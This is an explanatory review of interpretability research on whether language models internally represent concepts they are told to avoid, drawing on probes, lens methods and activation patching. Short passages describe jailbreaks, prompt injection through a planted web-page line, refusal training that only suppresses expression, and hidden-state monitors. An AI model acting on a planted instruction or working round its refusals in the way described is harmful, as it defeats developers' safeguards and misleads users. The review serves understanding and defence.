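# Do language models process content they are instructed to disregard?

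## What would it mean for a model to disregard something?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one small piece at a time, each continuing all the text before it. Users often want to keep something out of the result, so they may forbid a topic or tell the model to skip a passage. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and to continue with their task when a web page or email contains an instruction meant to divert them. People mostly judge these limits by the output, checking whether a forbidden word appears or whether the model refuses a request.

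A model's output alone doesn't show what the model computed to produce it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, give the example of a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The word "knife" never appears, but the description may still be full of cutting boards and chopping. In that case, the instruction has changed what the model expresses without removing what it represents. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, go further in the case of refusals, concluding that the training behind them does not wholly delete or even move harmful information inside a model, and only suppresses its direct expression.

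The general form of that view is the late-suppression hypothesis, according to which safeguards leave the early stages of processing unchanged and block only the output, near the end. If it is right, the model still forms the forbidden content in full, and a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse) only has to get past that final block. If it is wrong, a jailbreak has to undo more than the final block. But "disregard" and "process" each have several meanings, and an experiment can settle the question for one meaning without settling it for the others.

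### How a model gets from a prompt to a word

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a rare word such as "photoperiodism" may come out as several. Each token then gets a hidden state, a list of some thousands of numbers. At the start the list identifies the token and little else. It then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a small model such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and each layer revises it in two steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the steps like this, with $h_\ell$ for the hidden states after layer $\ell$:

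$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention step (Attn) moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes weights over the tokens available to it and mixes in their information in proportion to those weights. The feed-forward step (MLP) works on each token separately and often does the factual recall. In the prompt "Describe a kitchen. Do not mention knives", "Do not mention" can affect the hidden state at "knives" only through attention. Feed-forward steps probably add the information that knives are sharp and are kept near cutting boards.

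Both steps add to the hidden state rather than overwriting it. Apart from some rescaling, the state at any layer is the original token vector plus the sum of everything the layers have written so far. Content therefore doesn't fade on its own, and a layer can remove "knives" only by writing a vector that cancels it.

After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the hidden state of the most recent token by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

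$$P(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_L)$$

The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. One trip through the stack is a forward pass.

Attention at each token can use information only from that token and earlier ones. In the kitchen prompt, the hidden state at "kitchen" is therefore the same whether or not the sentence about knives follows. An instruction can change how a model processes the text after it, but not the text before it.

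The layers also run in order, each taking its input from the one directly below. Whatever the model has computed about the prohibition by layer 20 can therefore reach layer 21 and above at later tokens, but it can reach layer 5 only if the model writes it as a word that is then fed back in as input. "Early" in the late-suppression hypothesis means low in the stack, not near the beginning of the text. The very lowest layers have had little computation with which to distinguish a forbidden topic from a permitted one, so it would not be surprising if a safeguard left them unaffected.

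Developers train language models in two stages. They first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to reward preferred ones. Shrivastava and Holtzman point out that base models do not refuse requests; models learn to refuse in post-training. Since a post-trained model is a base model with adjusted weights, researchers can run the same text through both and compare the hidden states. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires all its knowledge in the first stage and that post-training mostly teaches style. That would fit well with late suppression but does not entail it, since a change of style could begin at any layer.

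### Four tasks under one word

The tasks that people describe as disregarding something differ in, among other things, whether they change the model's weights. Post-training changes the weights used for every prompt, while an instruction in the prompt leaves them unchanged. The kitchen example can illustrate all of these tasks.

| Task | Kitchen version | Source of the limit | What success looks like |
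|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioning a concept | "Describe a kitchen. Do not mention knives." | The prompt | A description with no knives in it |
| Ignoring a passage | The prompt contains a paragraph about knives, and the user tells the model to ignore it | The prompt | The description the model would have written without the paragraph |
| Declining a request | A user asks about kitchen knives, and the developer has trained the model to refuse that topic | Post-training | A refusal |
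| Not obeying a planted instruction | A user wants a summary of a web page about kitchens, and a line on the page tells AI systems to recommend a brand of knives | Mostly post-training, sometimes the prompt as well | An ordinary summary, with no recommendation |

To avoid mentioning knives, a model seems to need the concept of a knife, because something in its computation must identify which words and phrases to avoid, including "knife", "blade" and "the sharp thing by the cutting board". Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that following such an instruction may depend on keeping the concept available throughout, to check each candidate word against it. If so, finding "knife" in the hidden states would indicate that the safeguard is working rather than weak.

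Ignoring a passage is a harder standard to meet, because the passage should not affect the answer at all. A model could fail without mentioning or hinting at the passage, for instance by describing a professional kitchen when it would otherwise have described a family one.

To decline a question about knives, a model needs to recognise the topic well enough to tell it from a question about spoons. It doesn't need any other facts about knives. Whether it retrieves such facts anyway is an empirical question, which Shrivastava and Holtzman investigate.

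Planted instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection, differ from the other cases because the model may properly use the content as long as it doesn't obey it. A good summary of the web page might mention that it carries an advertisement for knives. Late suppression of the word "knife" would therefore be the wrong mechanism, and a model could represent the planted line in full detail and still be safe. This difference is enough reason not to extend a result about one of these tasks to another without new evidence.

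### Four senses of "process"

Suppose a prompt tells a model to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives, and the model complies. The model still processed the word "knives" in the weakest sense, because it encoded the word as a token and gave it a hidden state. This happens to every word in every prompt, so it isn't evidence about safeguards.

A stronger sense is that the model represented the meaning, so that its hidden states contain something that "knives" shares with "blades" and "what a cook chops onions with" but not with "spoons". In a still stronger sense, the model may have worked out an answer, so that "knife" was a leading candidate for the next word when the description reached the counter, before something made it less likely. This sense is fairly clear for a question with a one-word answer but less clear for a long answer, because a model writes a paragraph token by token,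 and before the first token its hidden states may not yet contain a finished paragraph to suppress.

Finally, the content may have affected the output. A cutting board in the description doesn't prove this, since most kitchens have one. Testing for an effect requires comparing the description with what the model writes when the prompt doesn't mention knives.

Ramnauth and Scassellati designed their prompts around comparisons of this sort, with concepts such as "white bear" in place of knives. They wrote five versions of each prompt. One only set the scene ("Describe an arctic environment"). In the others, they told the model to include a white bear, forbade white bears by name, forbade them by description without using the name, or forbade something unrelated, such as flowers. The version that avoids the name helps separate encoding from meaning, because if "white bear" is recoverable there,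 the word itself cannot be the source. The flowers version helps distinguish the effect of forbidding white bears from the effect of forbidding anything.

Some of the four senses can apply without the others. For example, a model might represent knives in detail without working out any sentence about them. The paragraph about knives might also influence the model's description even if "knife" was never a candidate word.

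### Instruments

The oldest of the tools in use is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced as a way of looking at what individual layers contribute. A researcher collects hidden states from texts about knives and from similar texts that have none, then fits a simple classifier to tell them apart. In the form that Ramnauth and Scassellati use, for a concept $c$ and hidden state $h$:

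$$f_c(h) = \sigma(w_c^\top h + b_c)$$

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and uses the function $\sigma$ to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on texts outside its training set, the concept is decodable at that layer.

The probe may be detecting a stand-in for knives, such as kitchen tools in general, so careful studies include near misses among the examples without knives. It may also be flexible enough to fit any labels. A standard check is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first one's. A failed probe does not show that the information is missing, since the model may hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Rising accuracy with depth also needs careful interpretation. In the networks that *Understanding intermediate layers using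 linear classifier probes* examined, classes became steadily easier to separate with depth as an indirect result of training the last layer to separate them.

Unlike a probe, the logit lens does not need a concept chosen in advance. It applies the unembedding matrix directly to the hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and gives a ranked list of words. If a model suppresses "knife" late, the list for the unfinished description "On the counter, next to the cutting board, lies a" should show "knife" near the top at some middle layer and something like "towel" at the end. The method assumes that middle layers arrange information in the same way as the last one, which is roughly true of the late layers but not of earlier ones. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final output. On questions with an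 unspoken intermediate step, it tends to show the answer instead of that step. This makes it a poor choice for studying suppression, which concerns content that does not reach the output.

The J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. It corrects the logit lens in another way, by measuring what a hidden state does to later computation. Nudge one number in a hidden state at layer $\ell$ and the final-layer states shift a little, at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these sensitivities. The J-lens averages it over a thousand prompts, over token positions $t$ and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward:

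$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \ge t}{\mathrm{average}}\; \frac{\partial h_L^{(t')}}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}}$$

To read a hidden state, a researcher multiplies it by this averaged table and then scores the vocabulary as the model does after its last layer:

$$\text{word scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is again a list of words. Because of the averaging, the list shows what the hidden state disposes the model to say in general, now or later, rather than in this context. Each word in the vocabulary gets a direction in hidden-state space, and only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The paper calls the set of such small combinations the J-space. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in hidden states. The lens can miss anything the model represents outside the J-space,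 or anything that takes more than one token to name.

The J-lens also produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, where the late-suppression hypothesis needs evidence. *Verbalizable Representations* leaves open whether these layers hold nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to pick it up. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give mathematical reasons to take the second explanation seriously. They show that the averaged Jacobian equals the best linear prediction of the final states only when hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Real hidden states deviate from this distribution, and the layers between them and the output are not linear either. In Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, the errors from both sources were larger in layers further from the output. Failing to find a forbidden concept with the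 J-lens in an early layer is therefore no evidence that the model isn't processing it there.

Probes and lenses only observe. Activation patching intervenes: a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies part of the hidden states from one run into the other, and lets the computation continue. For a set of components $S$, an input $x$, borrowed states $\tilde h_S$ and some measure $M$ of the output, the effect is

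$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

In the kitchen example, $x$ might be the half-finished description with a prohibition on knives, and the other input might be the same text with a prohibition on spoons. $M$ would be the score for "knife" as the next word. If copying in the hidden state from the spoons run raises that score, the state it replaced was helping to keep "knife" out. The method has limits. Patching one route may change nothing if the model has a second route to the same result, and the researcher must choose which layer and token to patch.

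### Decodable and used

A probe that finds "knives" in a hidden state shows that the information is there, but later computation may not depend on it. For example, a probe could very likely recover "knives" from the last layer's hidden state over that word in the prompt. Yet attention reads only from the layer below, and there is no layer above the last one, so no later token can draw on this state. The state is used only to predict the word after "knives", which the prompt has already fixed, so it has no effect on the description.

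Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both the same pattern and its reverse in an experiment. They trained a 12-layer image model to count black shapes on a grid. The model treats each tile of the picture as a token and gives its answer from one extra summary token. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the tiles that held shapes with more than 90 percent accuracy, but patching those tiles did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did worse on the same tiles, yet copying one of them from a picture with two shapes into a picture with one could change the model's answer from 1 to 2. Results from a toy model are limited evidence about chatbots, but they show that probe accuracy can overstate or understate how much a model uses the content, and that content can be easiest to read in a layer where it does not affect the answer.

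The gap between reading and use is less clear in language models, but it still exists. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model followed an instruction to answer factual questions wrongly. They split a hidden state at layer 20 into about 16,000 features and ranked them twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice of "True" or "False" was to them. The top hundred features on the two lists had 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. On statements not used in the ranking, the difference was smaller, with 12 percent flipped for the shared features and 8.5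 percent for the probe-only ones. The probe-only features therefore did affect the answers, but less than their weight in the probe would suggest. *Verbalizable Representations* reports a related case, in which the J-lens shows the name of a passage's language during several tasks but only some of the answers depend on it.

A probe can also decode content that is missing from the output when no safeguard is involved. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model gave a wrong answer. In one condition, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 74 percent of the time, where chance was about 2 percent. So when a probe finds a forbidden word that the output lacks, that doesn't establish that the word was blocked late in processing, because ordinary mistakes can produce the same pattern.

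To show use, a researcher has to change the hidden state and watch the output. Besides patching, one can delete the probe's own direction $w$ from it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If deleting information changes a model's behaviour, that information probably mattered. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may still be using the information even if its behaviour stays the same, since it can hold a second copy. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and does not establish whether the suppressed concept plays a causal role.

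### The late-suppression hypothesis as three claims

With these distinctions in hand, the hypothesis splits into claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim is that early processing is unchanged, so the lower layers should handle forbidden content the same way with or without a safeguard. To test this, researchers can compare the same words after two different instructions, or compare a base model with its post-trained version. The words have to come after the instruction, because later text can't affect a decoder-only model's hidden states for earlier words. Equal decodability is limited evidence, since a probe might find "knives" equally well in both runs even if much else about the hidden states had shifted. The most useful layers to compare start perhaps a quarter of the way up, where the model has processed the text enough to recognise what the safeguard is about.

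Another claim is that the block arises late. Patching can locate it by replacing the hidden state of the last token in the half-finished sentence about the counter with the one from the spoons run, first at layer 1, then at layer 2, and so on. The layers above the patch still have access to the prohibition on knives. If the patch brings "knife" back even at layer 10, the layers above 10 add no significant block. If it works only from layer 25 on, the layers just below 25 are doing the blocking. "Late" is somewhat imprecise, but a block that forms halfway up would contradict the hypothesis as stated, while still leaving room for a good deal of processing before it. The layer where a refusal becomes decodable is also easy to confuse with the layer where it starts to affect the output.

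The last claim is that the content returns once the block is removed. This claim concerns recoverability. It bears most directly on jailbreaks and is the easiest to misread. Suppose a researcher disables the block at layer 20 of 32 and "knife" appears. The word may already have been present in the hidden states, or the twelve remaining layers may have produced it from "kitchen" and "cutting board", as they would in any description of a kitchen. Only evidence from the blocked run, from before the block was removed, can distinguish the two. Although the user gets the forbidden answer either way, the difference should matter to developers, because a monitor that scans hidden states for forbidden content can only catch content that is already there.

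None of the three guarantees the others. Post-training could alter a model's processing from the lower layers up, and a simple change of wording could still get around it. If a forbidden answer takes pages of written reasoning that the model never begins, a block could operate in the last few layers and the model would still have computed almost none of that answer.

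## Do instructions change how a text is read, or only what is said about it?

It is fairly easy to test whether an instruction in a prompt leaves early processing unchanged. Researchers can compare the hidden states over the same passage under different instructions. If the passage comes before the instruction, no experiment is needed, because under causal attention a passage's hidden states can't depend on later text.

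### Before or after the passage

Suppose a user writes two lines in this order:

> There is a knife by the sink.
>
> Ignore the line above and describe a kitchen.

Write $h_\ell^{(t)}$ for the hidden state of the token at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Since attention runs only backwards,

$$h_\ell^{(t)} = F_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1}^{(1)}, \ldots, h_{\ell-1}^{(t)}\big)$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for everything that layer $\ell$ does. At the bottom of the stack, each state depends only on its own token. After one layer, the state at position $t$ can depend on tokens 1 to $t$, and further layers never add a later token to that list. So at every layer, the hidden state at "knife" depends on "There is a knife" and on nothing that follows.

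The model can therefore ignore the first line only at later tokens. Attention at those tokens can give the first line little weight, or the layers there can cancel the information drawn from it. A probe that detects "knife" in the activations at the first line is not evidence that the model follows instructions badly, because it would detect the same in a model that followed them perfectly.

Now reverse the order:

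> Ignore the line below and describe a kitchen.
>
> There is a knife by the sink.

When the instruction comes first, attention at "knife" can reach back to "Ignore". In the first layer, it can use only the raw word vectors of the instruction. Some layers up, the model may have combined "ignore", "line" and "below" into something closer to a command about what comes next. From there on, the model could process "knife" differently, perhaps by adding fewer facts about knives or by marking the whole line as one to skip, though nothing in the architecture forces it to.

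What comes before a text can certainly matter for how well a model handles it. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about passages. The models averaged 69.3 percent when the passage came first. When it came after the question and the answer options, they averaged 54.5 percent, about what they scored with no passage at all. Older kinds of model whose attention runs in both directions showed almost no difference between the two orders (0.02 points), so the cause is probably the direction of attention. With the passage last, the options' hidden states $h_O$ carry no information about the passage $C$ beyond what the question $Q$ and the options $O$ already give:

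$$I(h_O; C \mid Q, O) = 0$$

The model then has to match the options to the passage at the final step, using option states it computed without the passage. When Ok and Lee kept the better order, with the passage first, but blocked attention from the options to the passage, accuracy fell by 26.8 points.

They also found two partial remedies. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points, and asking for step-by-step reasoning roughly halved the gap. Both add tokens after the passage, and these tokens can draw on everything before them. A model that gets its instruction last could presumably do something similar by restating parts of the passage as it reasons, because it would then process the restated words with the instruction available.

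### Yes/no questions about a passage

In those experiments, the earlier text supplied facts that the model needed. An instruction mostly supplies a task, and its effect on reading seems to be much smaller. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, measured it with five kinds of yes/no question:

- whether a sentence is grammatical
- whether it contains a stereotype
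- whether its reasoning is consistent
- whether it is plausible given what people know about the world ("Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's child" is not)
- whether the last sentence of a short story fits the events before it

The main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5. Each item appeared in three kinds of prompt: with the instruction before the passage, with the instruction after it, and with four solved examples but no instruction. At every layer, the researchers trained two probes to predict the correct answer, regardless of the model's output. One probe used the average hidden state over the passage, and the other used the average over the output tokens.

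Accuracy for the passage probes rose through the first half of the layers and peaked around layer 15. For the output probes, it peaked around layer 17. Across the three prompts, accuracy varied by at most 0.7 points either way over the passage and 2.2 points over the output. When the instruction comes last, the model processes the passage before seeing the instruction, so that prompt serves as a no-instruction baseline for reading. Compared with that baseline, putting the instruction first barely changed how well a probe could decode the answer from the passage.

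The researchers then used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare probe accuracy with the models' own accuracy, which averaged between 63 and 66 percent depending on the prompt. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across models, tasks and prompts, it was −0.15 for passage information and 0.62 for output information. Some of that difference is expected, since the output tokens are the answer, or very close to it. Within each task, item by item, passage information was associated with behaviour, though less closely than output information was (0.29 against 0.70 for world knowledge, and 0.37 against 0.56 for grammar), so the −0.15 shouldn't be taken to mean that what a model extracts from a passage is irrelevant to its answer.

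Correlations can't show where the instruction has its effect, so Waldis and colleagues also cut the attention links from the instruction to other tokens. When they cut the links to everything after the instruction, accuracy fell by 58 points, while the passage probes fell by 0.8 points and the output probes by 3.0. Accuracy with the instruction first had been about 66 percent, so it fell to roughly 8 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing "yes" or "no" at random. Much of the loss must therefore have come from answers that were neither word. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have lost their cue about the answer format, and they treat the 58-point drop as an upper bound.

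In a narrower and more informative test, the researchers hid the instruction only while the models read the passage, so the models could still use it when answering. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average, and the passage probes again lost 0.8. This means that on these tasks the models needed the instruction mainly when answering. The effect varied by task. Accuracy on grammar fell by 13 points, so having the question available while reading a sentence probably helps there. Accuracy on the short stories rose by 6 points, which suggests that the instruction had been interfering.

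One of the study's checks bears more directly on disregarded content. The researchers replaced the original instruction with an irrelevant one, which asked whether the text contained the letter "a" a certain number of times. Probes for the original property, such as grammaticality, lost about 10 points on the output tokens but only about 2 on the passage. The models still computed whether the sentence was grammatical or plausible, although the prompt didn't ask about either. In another check, the researchers reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". This lowered the models' accuracy by up to 20.9 points but had only a minor effect on the probes in either location.

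Still, none of these tasks includes an instruction to ignore anything. The model always has to judge the passage, and even counting letters requires attention to it. An instruction to skip the passage might have a stronger effect on how the model reads it, or no effect, and these results don't show which.

Probes found more information in larger models than in smaller ones, and the increase was greater over the output than over the passage. From the smallest Qwen-2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion), the information grew by 46 percent over the output and 30 percent over the passage. For OLMo-2, the increases were 30 and 20 percent. The difference between output and passage was more pronounced for instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Over the passage, tuned models had almost the same amount of information as their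 base versions in the lower layers and slightly more in the upper layers. Over the output, they had substantially more. Waldis and colleagues see this as consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis.

These results cover only one yes/no property per task. Probes with extra layers showed the same pattern, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the probes being linear. But averaging over the whole passage could hide a change that occurs at only a few words.

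### Which words become reportable

The J-lens can pick up changes of that sort because it reads one token at a time. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after one of two questions. One asked it to predict the next word, and the other asked it to name a property of the text, such as its tense. To predict the next word, the model must also be sensitive to that property, since a story set in the past needs a past-tense verb, but it doesn't have to name it.

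The word "past" appeared in the J-lens readings over the passage when the question was about when the events took place, but never when it was about the next word. With a passage that called for an adjective next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions when the model had to name the part of speech, and at none when it only had to continue the text. Dialect, register, grammatical number and tone gave similar results. The model's predictions fitted the property every time; for example, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour". So the model used the property under both questions, but the question determined whether the property's name entered the J-space.

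Here the instruction changes how the model reads the passage itself, well before it answers. This might be a sign of a larger change, because if the model re-encoded the whole text to suit its instructions, the J-lens would show only the part that corresponds to words. The researchers tested for this with 24 texts for each of four properties: programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. For programming language, they showed the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. Over the code, they measured the strength of words such as "python" in the J-lens and the response of a probe for real Python code. They had removed the probe's J-space component so that it responded only to the rest of the hidden state.

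The instruction to imagine typically raised the J-lens measure by several standard deviations, but it moved the probe by no more than about one for any of the four properties. Texts that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a sentence that really was in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list.

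This is fairly good evidence that the model kept representing the code as JavaScript while keeping "python" available for use, but weaker evidence that nothing else changed. Each property had only one probe, which measured the difference between real examples, and an instruction might alter the hidden state in a direction that none of the probes measured. The measurements also cover only the layers where the J-lens works, which start about a third of the way up the model.

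### What the reportable part is for

The label's presence in the J-space would matter little if the model never used it. To find out when it does, the researchers swapped one label for another. For two words with J-lens directions $v_s$ and $v_t$, let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$. The swap first estimates how much of each direction a hidden state contains, then exchanges the two amounts:

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

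Here $V^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, recovers the two amounts from the hidden state $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. The part of $h$ outside those two directions does not change.

One set of trials used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, and exchanged that language for another, such as Spanish for French. A second set used eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. A model that continues such a passage usually breaks its lines at the right column, so it must keep some count of characters. These trials exchanged counts in the forties for counts in the sixties.

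| Task | Is the label in the J-space? | Does the swap change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Answer a question that depends on the language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Detect a sentence in another language | Yes | Hardly ever |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that length | Yes, at the most positions | Yes |
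| Break a new line at the right width | No | No |

After the swap, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave the franc instead of the peseta as the pre-euro currency. Yet it continued the same passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The line-count results were similar. A model that had correctly given a length as 46 now gave 65, and its answer for the number's first letter changed from F to S, but its line breaks stayed where they were.

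The researchers call the tasks that the model can still do after such swaps "automatic" because they run without the J-space, though they note that this only partly matches what the word means when applied to people. They call the other tasks "flexible" because the model has to pass information to whichever operation the question requires.

Two details limit what the null results show. In the language trials, the researchers made the swap over the question's tokens, so the passage's hidden states remained Spanish and the model could have continued the text directly from them. In the line-break trials, the J-space held no count to swap, so the more interesting finding is that the model broke its lines correctly without one there. Neither detail affects the positive results. When the model reported a property or reasoned from it, it relied on the label in the J-space, even though the original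 passage was still available.

A broader test removed the J-space's contents instead of exchanging them. The researchers deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at each token across a band of layers, leaving in place those for words the model was already likely to say next. They tested Sonnet 4.5 this way on fourteen tasks. Even with the widest band, the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and grammatical acceptability, and finding an answer within a passage. It did much worse at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and answering questions with an unspoken intermediate step, scoring well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on these tasks. Its performance on school maths problems fell less when it could write out its working, perhaps because the written text then held information that the J-space would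 otherwise have had to hold.

### How the two studies fit together

Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions mostly don't change how a model reads a passage, while Anthropic's researchers saw a question change what the model represented over the same words. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two methods measure different things. A label that appears at three positions would hardly affect an average over a whole passage, and the J-space is only a small part of each hidden state. A probe for whether a sentence is grammatical also wouldn't detect that the word "adjective" had become available. The simplest account of both results is that most of the reading stays stable and a small, reportable part responds to instructions.

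Grammar doesn't fit this account neatly. Sonnet 4.5 could judge acceptability with most of its J-space removed, which suggests that it doesn't need a reportable label for the task. But in the attention-blocking experiment, performance fell most on grammar when the instruction couldn't reach the passage. Nobody has run both tests on the same model. Perhaps models of 7 or 8 billion parameters do the task differently from a much larger one, or perhaps the instruction changes something outside the J-space.

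Results on training are similarly split. The probes found little difference between base and tuned models over the passage, but the J-lens found one. In one example in *Verbalizable Representations*, a user mentions taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is", in the middle of the user's sentence, the post-trained model's readings included "unsafe" and "dangerous". With a normal dose of 1,000 milligrams, they included "safe". The base model's readings were words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses. Post-training had therefore changed how the model interpreted the text as it read, though a probe for some other property might well have found no difference.

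This supports the late-suppression hypothesis insofar as it holds that a model reads most of a text the same way whatever its instructions. It counts against the stricter version, in which instructions act only near the output, because the changes in the J-space appear over the passage and in the middle layers. The J-space is the part of the hidden state that the model draws on when it reports something or reasons from it. An instruction that kept a passage out of the J-space could therefore leave nearly all of the model's reading unchanged and still make the content much harder for the model to talk about. The content might still affect the model's tone, its choice of words or the language it writes in, since continuing a text doesn't seem to depend on the J-space.

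## Does forbidding a concept keep it out of the model's internal states?

A prohibition has to name or describe what it forbids, so the hidden states over the prompt are bound to contain some trace of the concept. The more informative questions are whether the concept is still present when the model writes its answer and whether it has any effect then.

### Probes for forbidden concepts

Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 136 scene-setting prompts and gave each one the five versions described earlier, which made 680 prompts. A probe takes one vector at a time and a prompt has many tokens, so they tried several ways of combining the hidden states. One was to average over only the tokens associated with the concept. The probes then gave these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

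| Layer | Concept not mentioned | Concept forbidden by name | Concept requested by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

At layer 0, the model has not yet processed the words "do not mention", but the probe already scores the forbidden concept at 0.80. Much of the score at higher layers probably also comes from the words "white bear" themselves. Prompts that leave the concept out have no such words to average over, so a large gap between them and the other prompts is almost inevitable. The gap between a forbidden and a requested concept is more informative because both prompts contain the words. From layer 8 up, the forbidden concept scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower than the requested one, which seems to be all that the prohibition itself changed at these tokens.

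Averaging over every token in the prompt reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the average still includes the forbidden words. At layer 1, this method gave 0.79 for a forbidden concept, 0.76 for a requested one and 0.16 for one the prompt didn't mention.

The indirect version of the prompt, which forbids "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", partly addresses the problem. Averaged over all layers, Llama's score was 0.14 when the prompt left the concept out, 0.55 when it forbade the concept by description, and 0.77 when it requested the concept by name. The scores for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT fell in the same order. This is good evidence that the models represented the meaning of the description, but it doesn't show that the concept lasts into the answer. A model that understands the phrase will represent a polar bear at those tokens whether it is told to mention one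 or avoid it.

In all three models, the gap in scores between the indirect prohibition and no mention was smallest in the middle third of the layers. In Llama, it was 0.44 in the lower third, 0.34 in the middle and 0.47 in the upper third. If the models erased the concept late in processing, the gap should have shrunk from the middle third to the upper third, but it grew. However, these scores are averaged over the prompt, before the model starts writing, when it has nothing to block.

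The last token of the prompt is a better place to look, because the model starts its answer from there. At layer 3, the probe's score at that token was 0.67 for a concept forbidden by name and 0.37 for a requested one. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a prohibition may briefly make the concept more accessible while the model parses the instruction. A simpler explanation is word order. Their sample prohibition, "Do not mention white bear", ends with the concept, whereas "Include white bear in the description" has three more words after it, and in the lowest layers a token's hidden state probably reflects mostly nearby tokens. The requested concept also scored slightly lower than a concept the prompt didn't mention (0.39), which would be hard to explain if the probe were tracking what the model was about to write.

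In the upper layers, the last-token scores for prohibitions fell, while those for requests stayed high. So in those layers, the state from which the model starts writing seems to hold less of a forbidden concept than of a requested one, as we would expect if the prohibition was working.

Psychologists have found that trying to suppress a thought can make it come to mind more. Ramnauth and Scassellati also considered this stronger effect in models, where it would make a forbidden concept easier to decode than a requested one. Apart from scattered cases like the one at layer 3, they found the opposite, with requested concepts scoring highest, forbidden ones somewhat lower and unmentioned ones far below. Because they only read the hidden states and never changed them, the scores don't show that the model used the concept.

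### What the prohibition did to the text

Llama never used the forbidden words, whether the prompt forbade the concept by name or by description. It used the same words in 48 percent of its outputs when the prompt requested the concept and in 10 percent when the prompt didn't mention it.

The zero needs some caution because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that contained a forbidden concept from their analysis of prohibitions. Their results cover 375 outputs for the direct prohibition, which named the concept, and 380 for the indirect one, which described it, compared with 408 for each of the other versions. If the missing outputs are the ones that broke the rule, the model broke it about 8 percent of the time under the direct prohibition and 7 percent under the indirect one, which would be only a little less often than the concept came up without any prohibition.

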